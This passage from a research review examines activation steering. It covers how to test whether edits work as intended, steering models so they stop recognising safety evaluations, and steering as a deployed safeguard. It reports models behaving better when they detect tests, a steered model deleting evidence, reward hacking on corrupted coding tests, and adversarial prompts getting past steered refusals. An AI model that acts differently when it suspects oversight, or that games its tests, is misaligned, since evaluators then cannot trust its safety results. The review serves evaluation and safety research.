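An edit that changed the stored state should give the right sign for both moves, whereas one that only made "plus" more likely would give the right sign for the first and the wrong sign for the second.

On questions where the original and edited states led to different bits, the model followed the edited state 80% of the time under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. With similar edits in random or unrelated directions, it did so about 2% of the time.

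In the move-swap test, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral rules. Since the bit has only two values, the model followed the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively.

The edited activity might still have contained a precomputed answer. To check, the researchers copied activity from a real occurrence of the new state that had led to a different next bit. Under the quaternion rules, the model's output matched the current move in 80% of cases and the copied run's answer in 20%. The gap was larger under the dihedral rules.

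Agreement was higher in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. The edit's effect could also last. When Qwen wrote its own record of the states under the dihedral rules, it followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. The effect persisted less reliably under the quaternion rules. The models also used the bit differently under the two sets of rules. Removing one attention connection eliminated 94% of the edit's effect under the quaternion rules, but no single component accounted for more than 24% under the dihedral rules.

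This is strong evidence that an edit can change a value and that the model can then compute with the new value. But the researchers had trained the model to write that value explicitly, which probably made it easier to locate and edit than most concepts people want to steer.

Function vectors looked nearly as good when judged by their outputs. On new quaternion questions, one produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay along the 16 directions that stored the hidden bit, and it changed the activity more than twice as much as the direct edit did. This alone doesn't prove that the vector worked by another route, because later layers could have converted it into the right internal value.

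### Testing a vector at its natural size

Ordinary language tasks often have no known rule for what should happen next, but researchers can still check whether a vector resembles a change that the model makes by itself. Shih and colleagues used function vectors to change verbs to the past tense in Qwen and to translate English into Spanish in Llama. These vectors did not resemble the models' own changes. They were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference between prompts, and did almost nothing at natural length.

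Copying the real activity from a correct prompt at that layer alone also failed to produce the answer, so the large vectors were not restoring a natural state there that was enough to produce it.

The effect of function vectors wasn't always specific to the task. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made the answer worse. But in Qwen, three other vectors built from real activity worked slightly better than the task's own function vector. They produced 61% to 67% of the effect of copying the correct activity at that layer and every later one, compared with 54% for the function vector and 18% for a random vector. Without these comparisons, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence for a special past-tense direction.

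In the add-then-subtract test, the effect survived only if the researchers subtracted the vector late in the network. Across two models and four tasks, unrelated vectors also began to change the answer at those depths, so even the surviving effect may not be specific to the task.

In a final test, Shih and colleagues kept the task but swapped its answer labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse, and part of it still favoured the old label. The vector was therefore not a general push towards the correct answer. These experiments used tasks and layers where steering worked, and the tests of natural size covered only one task in each model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

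### Reading and steering are different tests

A tool that reads a model's activity can fail to show whether an edit took the right route, because what can be read from a unit doesn't show whether that unit affects the output. In the three-unit network, the input can be read perfectly from the disconnected unit, which has no effect on the output. Nothing can be read from the dormant unit, even though it can change the output.

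*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared reading and steering on twelve tasks in six models. Nadaf derived the steering vectors from the average difference in activity between prompts with and without worked examples, and read the activity with the logit lens, the same kind of readout from intermediate layers that Billa used. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and reading did if the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of unsteered prompts.

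| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens could read the answer | 58 cases | 3 cases |
| Logit lens could not read the answer | 10 cases | 1 case |

Readability and steering usually went together, which fits Billa's finding that one helps to predict the other. In the ten exceptions, steering worked even though the answer wasn't readable. One of the largest gaps was for capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy but the logit lens never found the right token on more than 5.6% of prompts. Correcting for differences between layers closed hardly any of the gaps. A small neural network trained to read the activity recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

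Nadaf concludes that the vectors act more like instructions for later layers than like answers. When converted into words with the logit lens, they looked like nonsense, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring may exaggerate the gaps between steering accuracy and readability. For most tasks, a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the logit lens test covered only the answer's first token at the next position. An answer that began one token late could therefore count as steerable but unreadable.

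Inspecting steered activity also gives different results in different models. Steering the instruction-tuned Mistral model on a task about the colours of objects raised the logit lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%, but steering barely changed the score on similar cases in Llama and Gemma. A monitor that relies on the logit lens might therefore detect an edit in one model and miss it in another.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions about how models start training, the probability that a steered model's activity exactly matches the activity produced by any prompt is zero. This holds both for random steering vectors and for differences of averages. Even an unlimited list of prompts produces only separate points in a continuous space, and a steering vector would have to move the activity from one of those points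 exactly onto another. Someone could design a vector to force one match, but the activity would almost certainly diverge at the next token. They also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none.

Mishra and colleagues therefore warn that a successful steering attack doesn't show that users could get the same result with a prompt. But the theorem is only about exact equality, so a steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one and lead to the same words. The lack of a matching prompt also doesn't show that an edit took the wrong route, because by the same argument almost any steering vector, good or bad, produces a state that no prompt can.

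### An order for the tests

No study has tried all these checks as one sequence, but their cost and what they can rule out suggest an order:

1. **Compare the edit with other vectors.** Measure the effect on each input, then repeat the test with random vectors and vectors for unrelated tasks at the same length. If they work equally well, the chosen direction isn't specific to the behaviour.
2. **Copy the whole state.** Take the activity at the same place from a prompt that naturally produces the behaviour. This needs only a few extra runs. If it does nothing while the edit works, the edit isn't good evidence that the model normally uses that place. For an edit inside an MLP, also remove the part that later layers can't read.
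3. **Try the natural size.** Compare the edit's length with the natural difference between prompts, and run it at that length. A failure is a reason for suspicion, though a plateau can also cause it.
4. **Change what should happen next.** Swap the next operation, exchange the answer labels or change the context, so that the intended route and a simple push towards one answer predict different outputs. This takes more planning but gives the most direct evidence.
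5. **Subtract the vector later.** Repeat this at several layers, with unrelated vectors for comparison, to see when the effect no longer depends on the vector itself.
6. **Restrict the later layers.** Keep neurons within their natural ranges, and use freezing tests to find which components carry the effect. A pass still can't rule out an unusual combination of neurons that each look normal.

The logit lens can help choose a layer before the first step, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether an edit passes. Someone who needs only a particular output on a fixed set of prompts can stop after the first step. Anyone who expects the edit to work on other prompts should also complete the fourth step, even if the model's internal activity is too hard to analyse further.

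## Steering models that recognise safety tests

Before releasing a model, developers test it in invented situations where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence or sabotaging research. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Some evaluators try to remove this awareness by steering the model, then repeat the test to see whether it behaves worse.

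It is hard to tell when this kind of edit has failed. A failed vector for dogs is easy to spot because the text contains no dogs, but when a vector against evaluation awareness fails, the model carries on behaving well, as a trustworthy model would. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until its release.

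### Why a failed edit looks like a safe model

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The evaluator steers the model and sees no misbehaviour. Let q be the chance that steering removes the recognition, and assume that a bad model always misbehaves once the recognition is gone. The chance that the model is bad is now

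0.1(1 − q) / [0.1(1 − q) + 0.9]

If q is 1, this is zero. If q is 0.5, it is 5.3%. If q is 0.1, it is 9.1%, so the steered test provides almost no information. An evaluator who wrongly assumes that q is close to 1 will be far too confident in the model.

The usual evidence that steering worked is a fall in stated awareness, which is how often the model says it may be in a test. But recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it covers, in scenarios much like those developers use. A model's silence about a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. The paper also found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Awareness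 disappeared when the researchers removed metacognitive instructions, which concern the model's own thinking, from the system prompt.

Steering can also mislead in the other direction. A vector that damages a model's judgement could produce misbehaviour that real users would never see.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an early use of this method on a leading commercial model. During training, the model became much more likely to point out that a scenario looked like a test, and it almost stopped misbehaving in those scenarios. Anthropic wanted to know whether the two changes were connected.

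The researchers chose 14 vectors, ten of which were SAE latents for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from the activity at the last token of paired short prompts. One pair contrasted "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with a sentence describing an ordinary conversation. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at every token, and set the strengths by trial and error to keep the model coherent.

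The main test had 100 prompts, each giving the model an apparent opportunity to do something unethical. All 14 vectors lowered stated awareness, but only some of them made the model misbehave. The size of the effect also depended on the test:

| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical opportunities (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
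| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, a few percent means one or a few prompts. The result for financial crimes is hard to interpret. The model may be reliable in that situation, but it had mentioned a test in only 10% of cases, so there may have been little awareness for the vectors to remove.

To check whether any strong edit would cause misbehaviour, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents. These lowered stated awareness less than the chosen vectors did and caused no misaligned actions. If each ran on all 100 prompts, that is none in 1,000 attempts, compared with eight or nine in 100 for the most effective vector. This is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. However, the random latents had the same length as the chosen SAE latents, while the four vectors from prompt pairs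 had various lengths and so had no matching control.

In the card's most striking example, from one of those four, the model played an assistant that had shared a company's private techniques with students and found a chance to delete the evidence unseen. Without steering, it refused at length and never mentioned a test. With the testing vector subtracted, it did its routine tasks and deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't say so. But the steered model deleted the files without discussion, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have made the model's reasoning worse.

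The researchers also steered a version of the model from earlier in training. Almost every vector reduced its stated awareness of being tested to zero, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final version. Anthropic concludes that part of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness and part from better behaviour in general. Even at its worst, the steered final model misbehaved less than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the main scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones.

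These experiments show how steering along a direction affects the model, but not whether the model normally relies on that direction. To investigate this, the researchers tried to predict misbehaviour in 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version, using the activity of four SAE latents linked to awareness. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This makes it more plausible that they play some role when the model isn't steered, but they explained only a small part of the variation.

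In longer tests, another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Steering with two vectors increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random latents. In one scenario, the model learned that a mine it managed was poisoning villages. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, but it kept production going when the latent for suspicious content was suppressed. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

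Anthropic notes that this can happen without the model deliberately deceiving its testers, because recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles. Evaluators still face a similar problem, since real situations may not provide that reminder.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic used a narrower set of vectors and a better control. It derived all four vectors from contrasting prompts and subtracted them at every layer. The strength was about a tenth of the average size of the model's activity at the middle layer, but the effects add up across layers, and this was roughly the highest strength that didn't produce odd outputs. For controls, the team built vectors in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls are more demanding than random directions,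 which tend to have weak effects on models.

In the automated conversations, the vector contrasting testing with conversation lowered the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures.

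In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed close to zero with every steering vector, even where the model's stated awareness of being tested fell sharply. The vectors also caused no clear increase in flattery or in helping to deceive users. Scores on biology questions didn't change, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge.

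These null results are reassuring only if the model stopped recognising the tests. The researchers checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of the test if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested awareness. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness and substantially lowered this measure of unspoken awareness, but the model still counted as aware fairly often.

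The absolute level is difficult to interpret, because a response counts as aware if the oracle reports awareness on just one of 50 tokens. If the oracle did so wrongly on 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 64% of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count as aware by accident. Some of the remaining measured awareness could therefore be noise. Even so, a clean test result could be misleading if the model has stopped mentioning the test but may still recognise it.

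In an outside assessment, *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of this model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

### Models whose test behaviour is known

Nobody knows how Claude would have acted if it had taken these scenarios for real use, so the results with Claude can't show whether steering recovered the right behaviour. One solution is to train a model to do something harmless only when it recognises a test, so that the evaluator knows what a successful edit should do.

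Hua and colleagues used this approach in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to its code during tests but not in ordinary use. They made the steering vector from the model as it was before this training. A vector made afterwards might have suppressed type hints directly, without affecting the model's recognition of tests. The team concludes that steering can make such a model act as though it were deployed.

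The design rules out one way the edit could remove type hints without changing whether the model recognises a test, but others remain possible. For example, the edit could disrupt the model's coding habits in general. Reversing the vector during ordinary use would help check this. If the vector represents recognition of a test, type hints should appear, whereas general disruption probably wouldn't add them. A trained habit may also be easier to switch off than natural caution, which could depend on awareness of being tested in many ways.

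Anthropic took the prompts for two of its four Opus 4.6 vectors from this work. Both vectors had little effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, so a method that works on one specially trained model may not work on other models.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it was being tested, without saying that it had noticed the test. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker on every dataset. A sentence saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Steering vectors worked less well than these prompts.

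The marker depended heavily on whether the prompt described an evaluation, and steering with the vectors changed it less than one sentence in the prompt did. A small change in a steered safety test could therefore give false reassurance, because evaluation awareness may still strongly influence the result. Prompts aren't an easy replacement, though, because a model that is already suspicious might treat being told it isn't in a test as another sign that it is.

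An edit can also fail when there is strong evidence for the direction it uses. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using a model's activity. Across 35 models, the probes typically worked best a little under halfway through the network. But when the researchers added the same direction at a single layer in three models, behaviour hardly changed. Their measure, on which guessing would normally score 0.5, moved by at most 0.017. For this reason, they used several layers in their main steering experiments. An evaluator who tried only one layer on a safety test might have concluded that awareness made no difference.

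### What the vectors might be removing

Some researchers treat a rise in misbehaviour under steering as evidence of how the model would act when deployed. The matched controls in Anthropic's experiments and the larger effects in the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 support this view. Steering has also changed awareness and behaviour in open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six and found that steering towards evaluation increased stated awareness. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

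The same observations could have other causes. A vector might suppress only the words "this is a test" while the model still recognises the test. It might weaken the model's tendency to refuse, or disturb its reasoning in a way that shows up as misbehaviour. A vector could also have several of these effects at once, and their relative strength could vary between prompts.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives a reason to take the effect on refusal seriously. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, subtracting an evaluation vector lowered the refusal rate by about a quarter, from 31.0% to 23.1%, and stated awareness by about a fifth, from 14.0% to 11.0%. Editing a few neurons linked to stated awareness suppressed it far more at a similar refusal rate. Mentioning a test and refusing a request are therefore partly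 separate, and a vector can change refusal without much reducing the awareness it was meant to remove. The vector may still have affected refusal by changing whether the model recognised the test without saying so, which this comparison doesn't measure.

*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a smaller study of deliberate underperformance in Llama-3.1-8B, adds some doubt. The evaluation direction ranked a test prompt above a deployment prompt about 81% of the time but, as the title indicates, did not detect the underperformance itself. Because the study covers only one model of modest size, it is a warning about interpreting the direction rather than strong evidence about larger models.

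The other, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, has an awkward result for the view that recognising a test simply makes models behave better. Steering *towards* grading made the model's answers worse on several measures of character. A reader repeated the experiment and split the vector into a part for the evaluator and a part for the grading criterion:

| Steering | Agreeableness | Power-seeking |
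|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 19 |
| Original vector | 62 | 33 |
| Evaluator part only | 68 | 42 |
| Criterion part only | 70 | 13 |
| Random noise | 78 | 24 |

The two parts moved power-seeking in opposite directions, which the score for the whole vector didn't show. Automated grading isn't a safety test, and the reader describes the work as rushed. Random noise also raised power-seeking by 5 points, which gives some idea of how large a change must be to mean much.

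Anthropic raises a different possibility about Opus 4.6, that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would run the same check on a suspicious request from a real user. Steering would then remove a defence that the deployed model still has, and the steered test would overstate the danger. The vector would have removed real awareness of the test without recovering deployment behaviour.

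### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The explanations make different predictions if researchers steer a model in situations where its normal behaviour is known:

| Test | If the vector removes recognition | If it removes only the mention | If it disturbs the model generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract it from a model trained to show a harmless habit only under test | The habit disappears | The habit remains | The habit may weaken, along with unrelated ones |
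| Add it to the same model in ordinary use | The habit appears | The habit stays absent | The habit stays absent |
| Subtract it in scenarios that the model takes for real use | Little changes | Little changes | Behaviour changes here too |
| Replace it with unrelated vectors of the same size | They have little effect | They have little effect | They have a similar effect |

The first two tests need a specially trained model, so they can validate a method but not a result on Claude. The third can use the model under evaluation, but it requires scenarios that the model can't recognise as tests. Such scenarios are becoming possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The models tested couldn't reliably distinguish these scenarios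 from real use.

An evaluator could use scenarios like these to check steering by writing two versions of the same situation, one obviously a test and one realistic, then comparing the steered model in the first with the unsteered model in the second. Similar behaviour would support the claim that steering recovers how the model acts in real use. If the steered model behaved much worse, the vector would be causing damage or removing a useful defence. If it behaved better, it would probably still have some awareness of being tested.

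Steering the model in the realistic version as well would help separate those explanations. The model should have little test awareness to remove there, so a large change would show the vector does something else. This result wouldn't distinguish general damage from the loss of the model's habit of checking for misuse, but either would mean the original test had overstated the danger.

Before trying any steering vector, an evaluator could run an easier check by adding a note to the prompt saying that it is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models that a prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. For almost all the models, stated awareness rose and the models' own values biased their answers much less. The paper infers that hidden awareness was probably not causing the original bias, since a model that already recognised the test should not have changed when told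 about it. If the note greatly improves a model's behaviour, then awareness affects that behaviour and the model hadn't been fully acting on it, though the note could also work partly as a hint to be careful. No change would be ambiguous, because the model might already have recognised the test or awareness might not affect its behaviour.

The easiest of these tests is to steer with unrelated vectors, but two or three aren't enough to show how widely their effects vary. With 50 unrelated vectors of the same length as the awareness vector, an evaluator could see whether the awareness vector's effect stood out. Outsiders can run this test on open models, and researchers have already applied Anthropic's method to one, GLM-5, in a blackmail scenario.

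### The position in late 2026

Evaluation awareness has increased since these experiments. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model shows significantly more stated awareness than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. That judgement depends partly on methods like steering, so the same doubts apply to it.

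The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model didn't necessarily conclude that it was being tested, but evaluators can't simply discard every run in which it considered the possibility. Out of 1,000 runs, only about 40 would remain, and a model that misbehaved in 5% of them would do so about twice. Those 40 might also be unusual, for example because the scenario gave the model less to do.

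In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the Institute's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. UK AISI has also tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage research, and advises caution in interpreting the results because evaluation awareness is rising.

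Steering is attractive here because it doesn't require a test that fools the model. Anthropic used it to evaluate Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to a model's internals to do the same. Without that access, Apollo says, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

However, the method may stop working. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* bases its forecast on models that correct themselves while being steered. A model steered away from test awareness could similarly regain it partway through a long task, when the scenario offers a new clue. The vector itself could also become a clue, since some models can report that their internal activity has been altered, and an ordinary user cannot alter it.

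So far the evidence for this forecast is indirect. Steering still sharply lowered stated awareness in Opus 4.6, and in Rivera and Africa's experiments, training models to detect steering vectors didn't make them resist steering. Evaluators could watch for resistance by building the same vectors for each new model and recording the strength needed to halve stated awareness. If that strength kept rising towards the level at which the text breaks down, or if awareness returned late in long transcripts, steered tests would be becoming less informative, even if models still passed them.

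## Deciding whether steering can be relied on as a safeguard

A developer who relies on steering to keep a released model safe needs the edit to work the first time, whereas an evaluator who doubts a steered test result can rerun the test with another vector. The edit must work on requests that nobody has tested, including some from people trying to defeat it. Steering can backfire on ordinary questions and weaken on reworded ones, so a good average score is not enough for this use.

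### Holding a model to its usual character

The most promising results come from edits to a model's character. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure writes questions about a trait, five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the average difference in the model's activity between the two sets of answers.

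*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for flattery and fabrication in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Subtracting the vectors during generation lowered the models' scores for these traits from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. The answers stayed coherent except when strong steering away from fabrication lowered Llama-3.1-8B's coherence score to 40%. The effect of persona vectors doesn't seem to depend on the scorer, since three evaluation models in *PERSONA* (2026) all gave steadily higher trait scores as steering strength increased.

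These models showed little of either trait to begin with. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a prompt persuades the model to play a character who will help with harmful requests. They had three models answer the same questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a ghost and a jester. They then subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the model's normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. Activity far from the normal end made harmful answers more likely, though not certain. For example, a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

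Instead of adding the same amount at every token, Lu and colleagues set a minimum. They call this activation capping:

h becomes h + max(0, τ − h·v)·v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is how far the activity h lies along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10, a token at 14 stays as it is, and a token at 7 moves up by 3. To get a useful effect, the team had to do this at several neighbouring layers: 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

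Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw them out. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. Capping also helped in long conversations where nobody was attacking the model. In one, the unedited Llama gradually encouraged a distressed simulated user to withdraw from other people, while the capped model suggested seeking support from them.

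A 60% reduction is a large improvement, but it leaves many failures. The prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so capping would leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best layers and threshold using the same tests they report results on, which tends to make the results look better than they are. They describe putting such edits into production as an open challenge.

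### Adjusting the edit to the input

Capping is one of several methods that depend on the input. Conditional activation steering, which *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes, uses the prompt to determine whether to steer. *Where to Steer* (2026) predicts which layer to edit for each prompt.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjust the strength at each token. They noticed that an instruction in the prompt changes the model's activity a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally everywhere. They trained a small function to imitate the instruction's effect:

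strength at a token = m · max(0, w·h + b)

The training sets w and b, and m is an overall multiplier. They then compared how strongly each method produced a trait when its answers were as coherent as those from prompting:

| Model | Fixed strength, one layer | Adjusted, one layer | Fixed strength, all layers | Adjusted, all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
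| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Adjusting the steering strength helped a lot when the edit covered a single layer, but made little difference when it covered every layer. The test measured how well steering produced three traits (evil, flattery and fabrication) rather than how well it prevented them.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested prevention more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose automatic tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. They built one vector from the difference between the model's activity when it decided to cheat and when it declined, and limited how far activity could move in the cheating direction. They trained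 another vector directly to make honest statements more likely.

| Condition | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original, uncorrupted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Loosest cap | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Strictest cap | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Trained vector, added at every token | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The simple addition did at least as well as the cap, even though the cap leaves most of the model's activity unchanged. Written rules did nearly as well as either.

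The edits transferred only partly to other kinds of task. On written questions unrelated to programming, the first vector lowered cheating from 42% to 28%. A vector trained with statements better suited to these questions lowered it to 6%, but the share of broken answers rose from 4% to 11%. The team also had to use 91 of the 400 new examples to choose new strengths and thresholds, because the model's activity was distributed differently on these questions. A deployed safeguard would have to work on new kinds of request without anyone recalibrating it first.

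Some methods steer less when a prompt is unfamiliar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt with a reference set and weakens the edit, or switches it off, if the prompt is too unusual. This is a sensible way to protect a model's abilities, but it could be a serious weakness in a safeguard, because an attacker might only need to write a strange enough prompt to avoid the edit. The rewording tests of ODESteer also showed that adapting to the input doesn't guarantee robustness.

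### What an ordinary safety check misses

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods and checked whether each weakened the models' general ability, their refusal of harmful requests, or their refusal of harmful requests that followed an adversarial prompt. The last check combined 25 adversarial prompts with 100 harmful requests.

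The edits did their job, making the models answer more of the harmless questions. General ability mostly held up too. The clear exception was one method in Qwen, which lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%. The two safety checks gave very different results, with changes in percentage points across the five methods:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Safe answers with adversarial prompts, unsteered | Change with steering |
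|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Under adversarial prompts, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the researchers had tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests by including them in the examples used to build the vectors. Similarly, in a second experiment, models steered to follow the information in a document still answered correctly without one, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

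The model's activity suggests a reason. In Qwen, an adversarial prompt shifted the model's activity on harmful requests towards the region where harmless ones normally lie. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests then also makes it more likely to answer the disguised harmful ones.

These edits show that an edit can pass the first two checks and fail the third, but because they pushed models towards answering, they don't show that an edit towards refusing would fail. The proposed reason is also worrying for safeguards, because an edit that switches on when it detects harm may stay off if the model internally represents the request as harmless. Capping reduced harm from adversarial prompts, but those came from an existing dataset, so they weren't written to defeat the cap. Goyal and Daumé suggest that tuning vectors on known attacks might help, though the protection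 may not extend to new ones.

The side effects a developer finds can also depend on which safety test they use. Tang and colleagues studied preventative steering, which adds a persona vector while a model trains on bad examples and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the weights. They found almost no change in general knowledge or coherence, but large changes in refusal. With the fabrication vector, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. Fabrication stayed at 70% or more in every model. Training on the fabricated examples had badly weakened refusal, so much of the improvement in refusal may have been repair of that damage.

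The benchmarks gave conflicting results for the flattery vector. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. These are single runs, so the small changes could be noise, but a developer who ran only one benchmark would have missed the conflict.

A drop in the unwanted behaviour does not always mean that steering worked as intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, and this was not visible in the overall scores.

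### Other languages and further training

Most steering vectors come from English prompts. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant axis of Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, so noise explains only a small part of the difference.

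The direction still worked fairly well in other languages. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant lowered harmful answers to a persona attack from 51% to 23%, and the English direction did almost as well as each language's own. The threshold was a bigger problem because the model's normal activity in all 30 languages lay below the minimum calibrated on English. A cap that leaves a typical English answer alone would therefore alter typical answers in all 30, especially in the languages with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap in these languages, so how much it would harm users is unknown.

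Developers also keep training their models. Some edits can go into the weights permanently, so that no extra program has to apply them at run time. To stop a layer from writing along a direction v of length 1, for example, a developer can replace its output matrix W with

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested whether embedded steering edits survive ordinary training that isn't meant to undo them. The study covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two edits, one that suppressed refusal and one that shortened answers. The edits lasted when the new training data didn't contradict them and weakened when it did.

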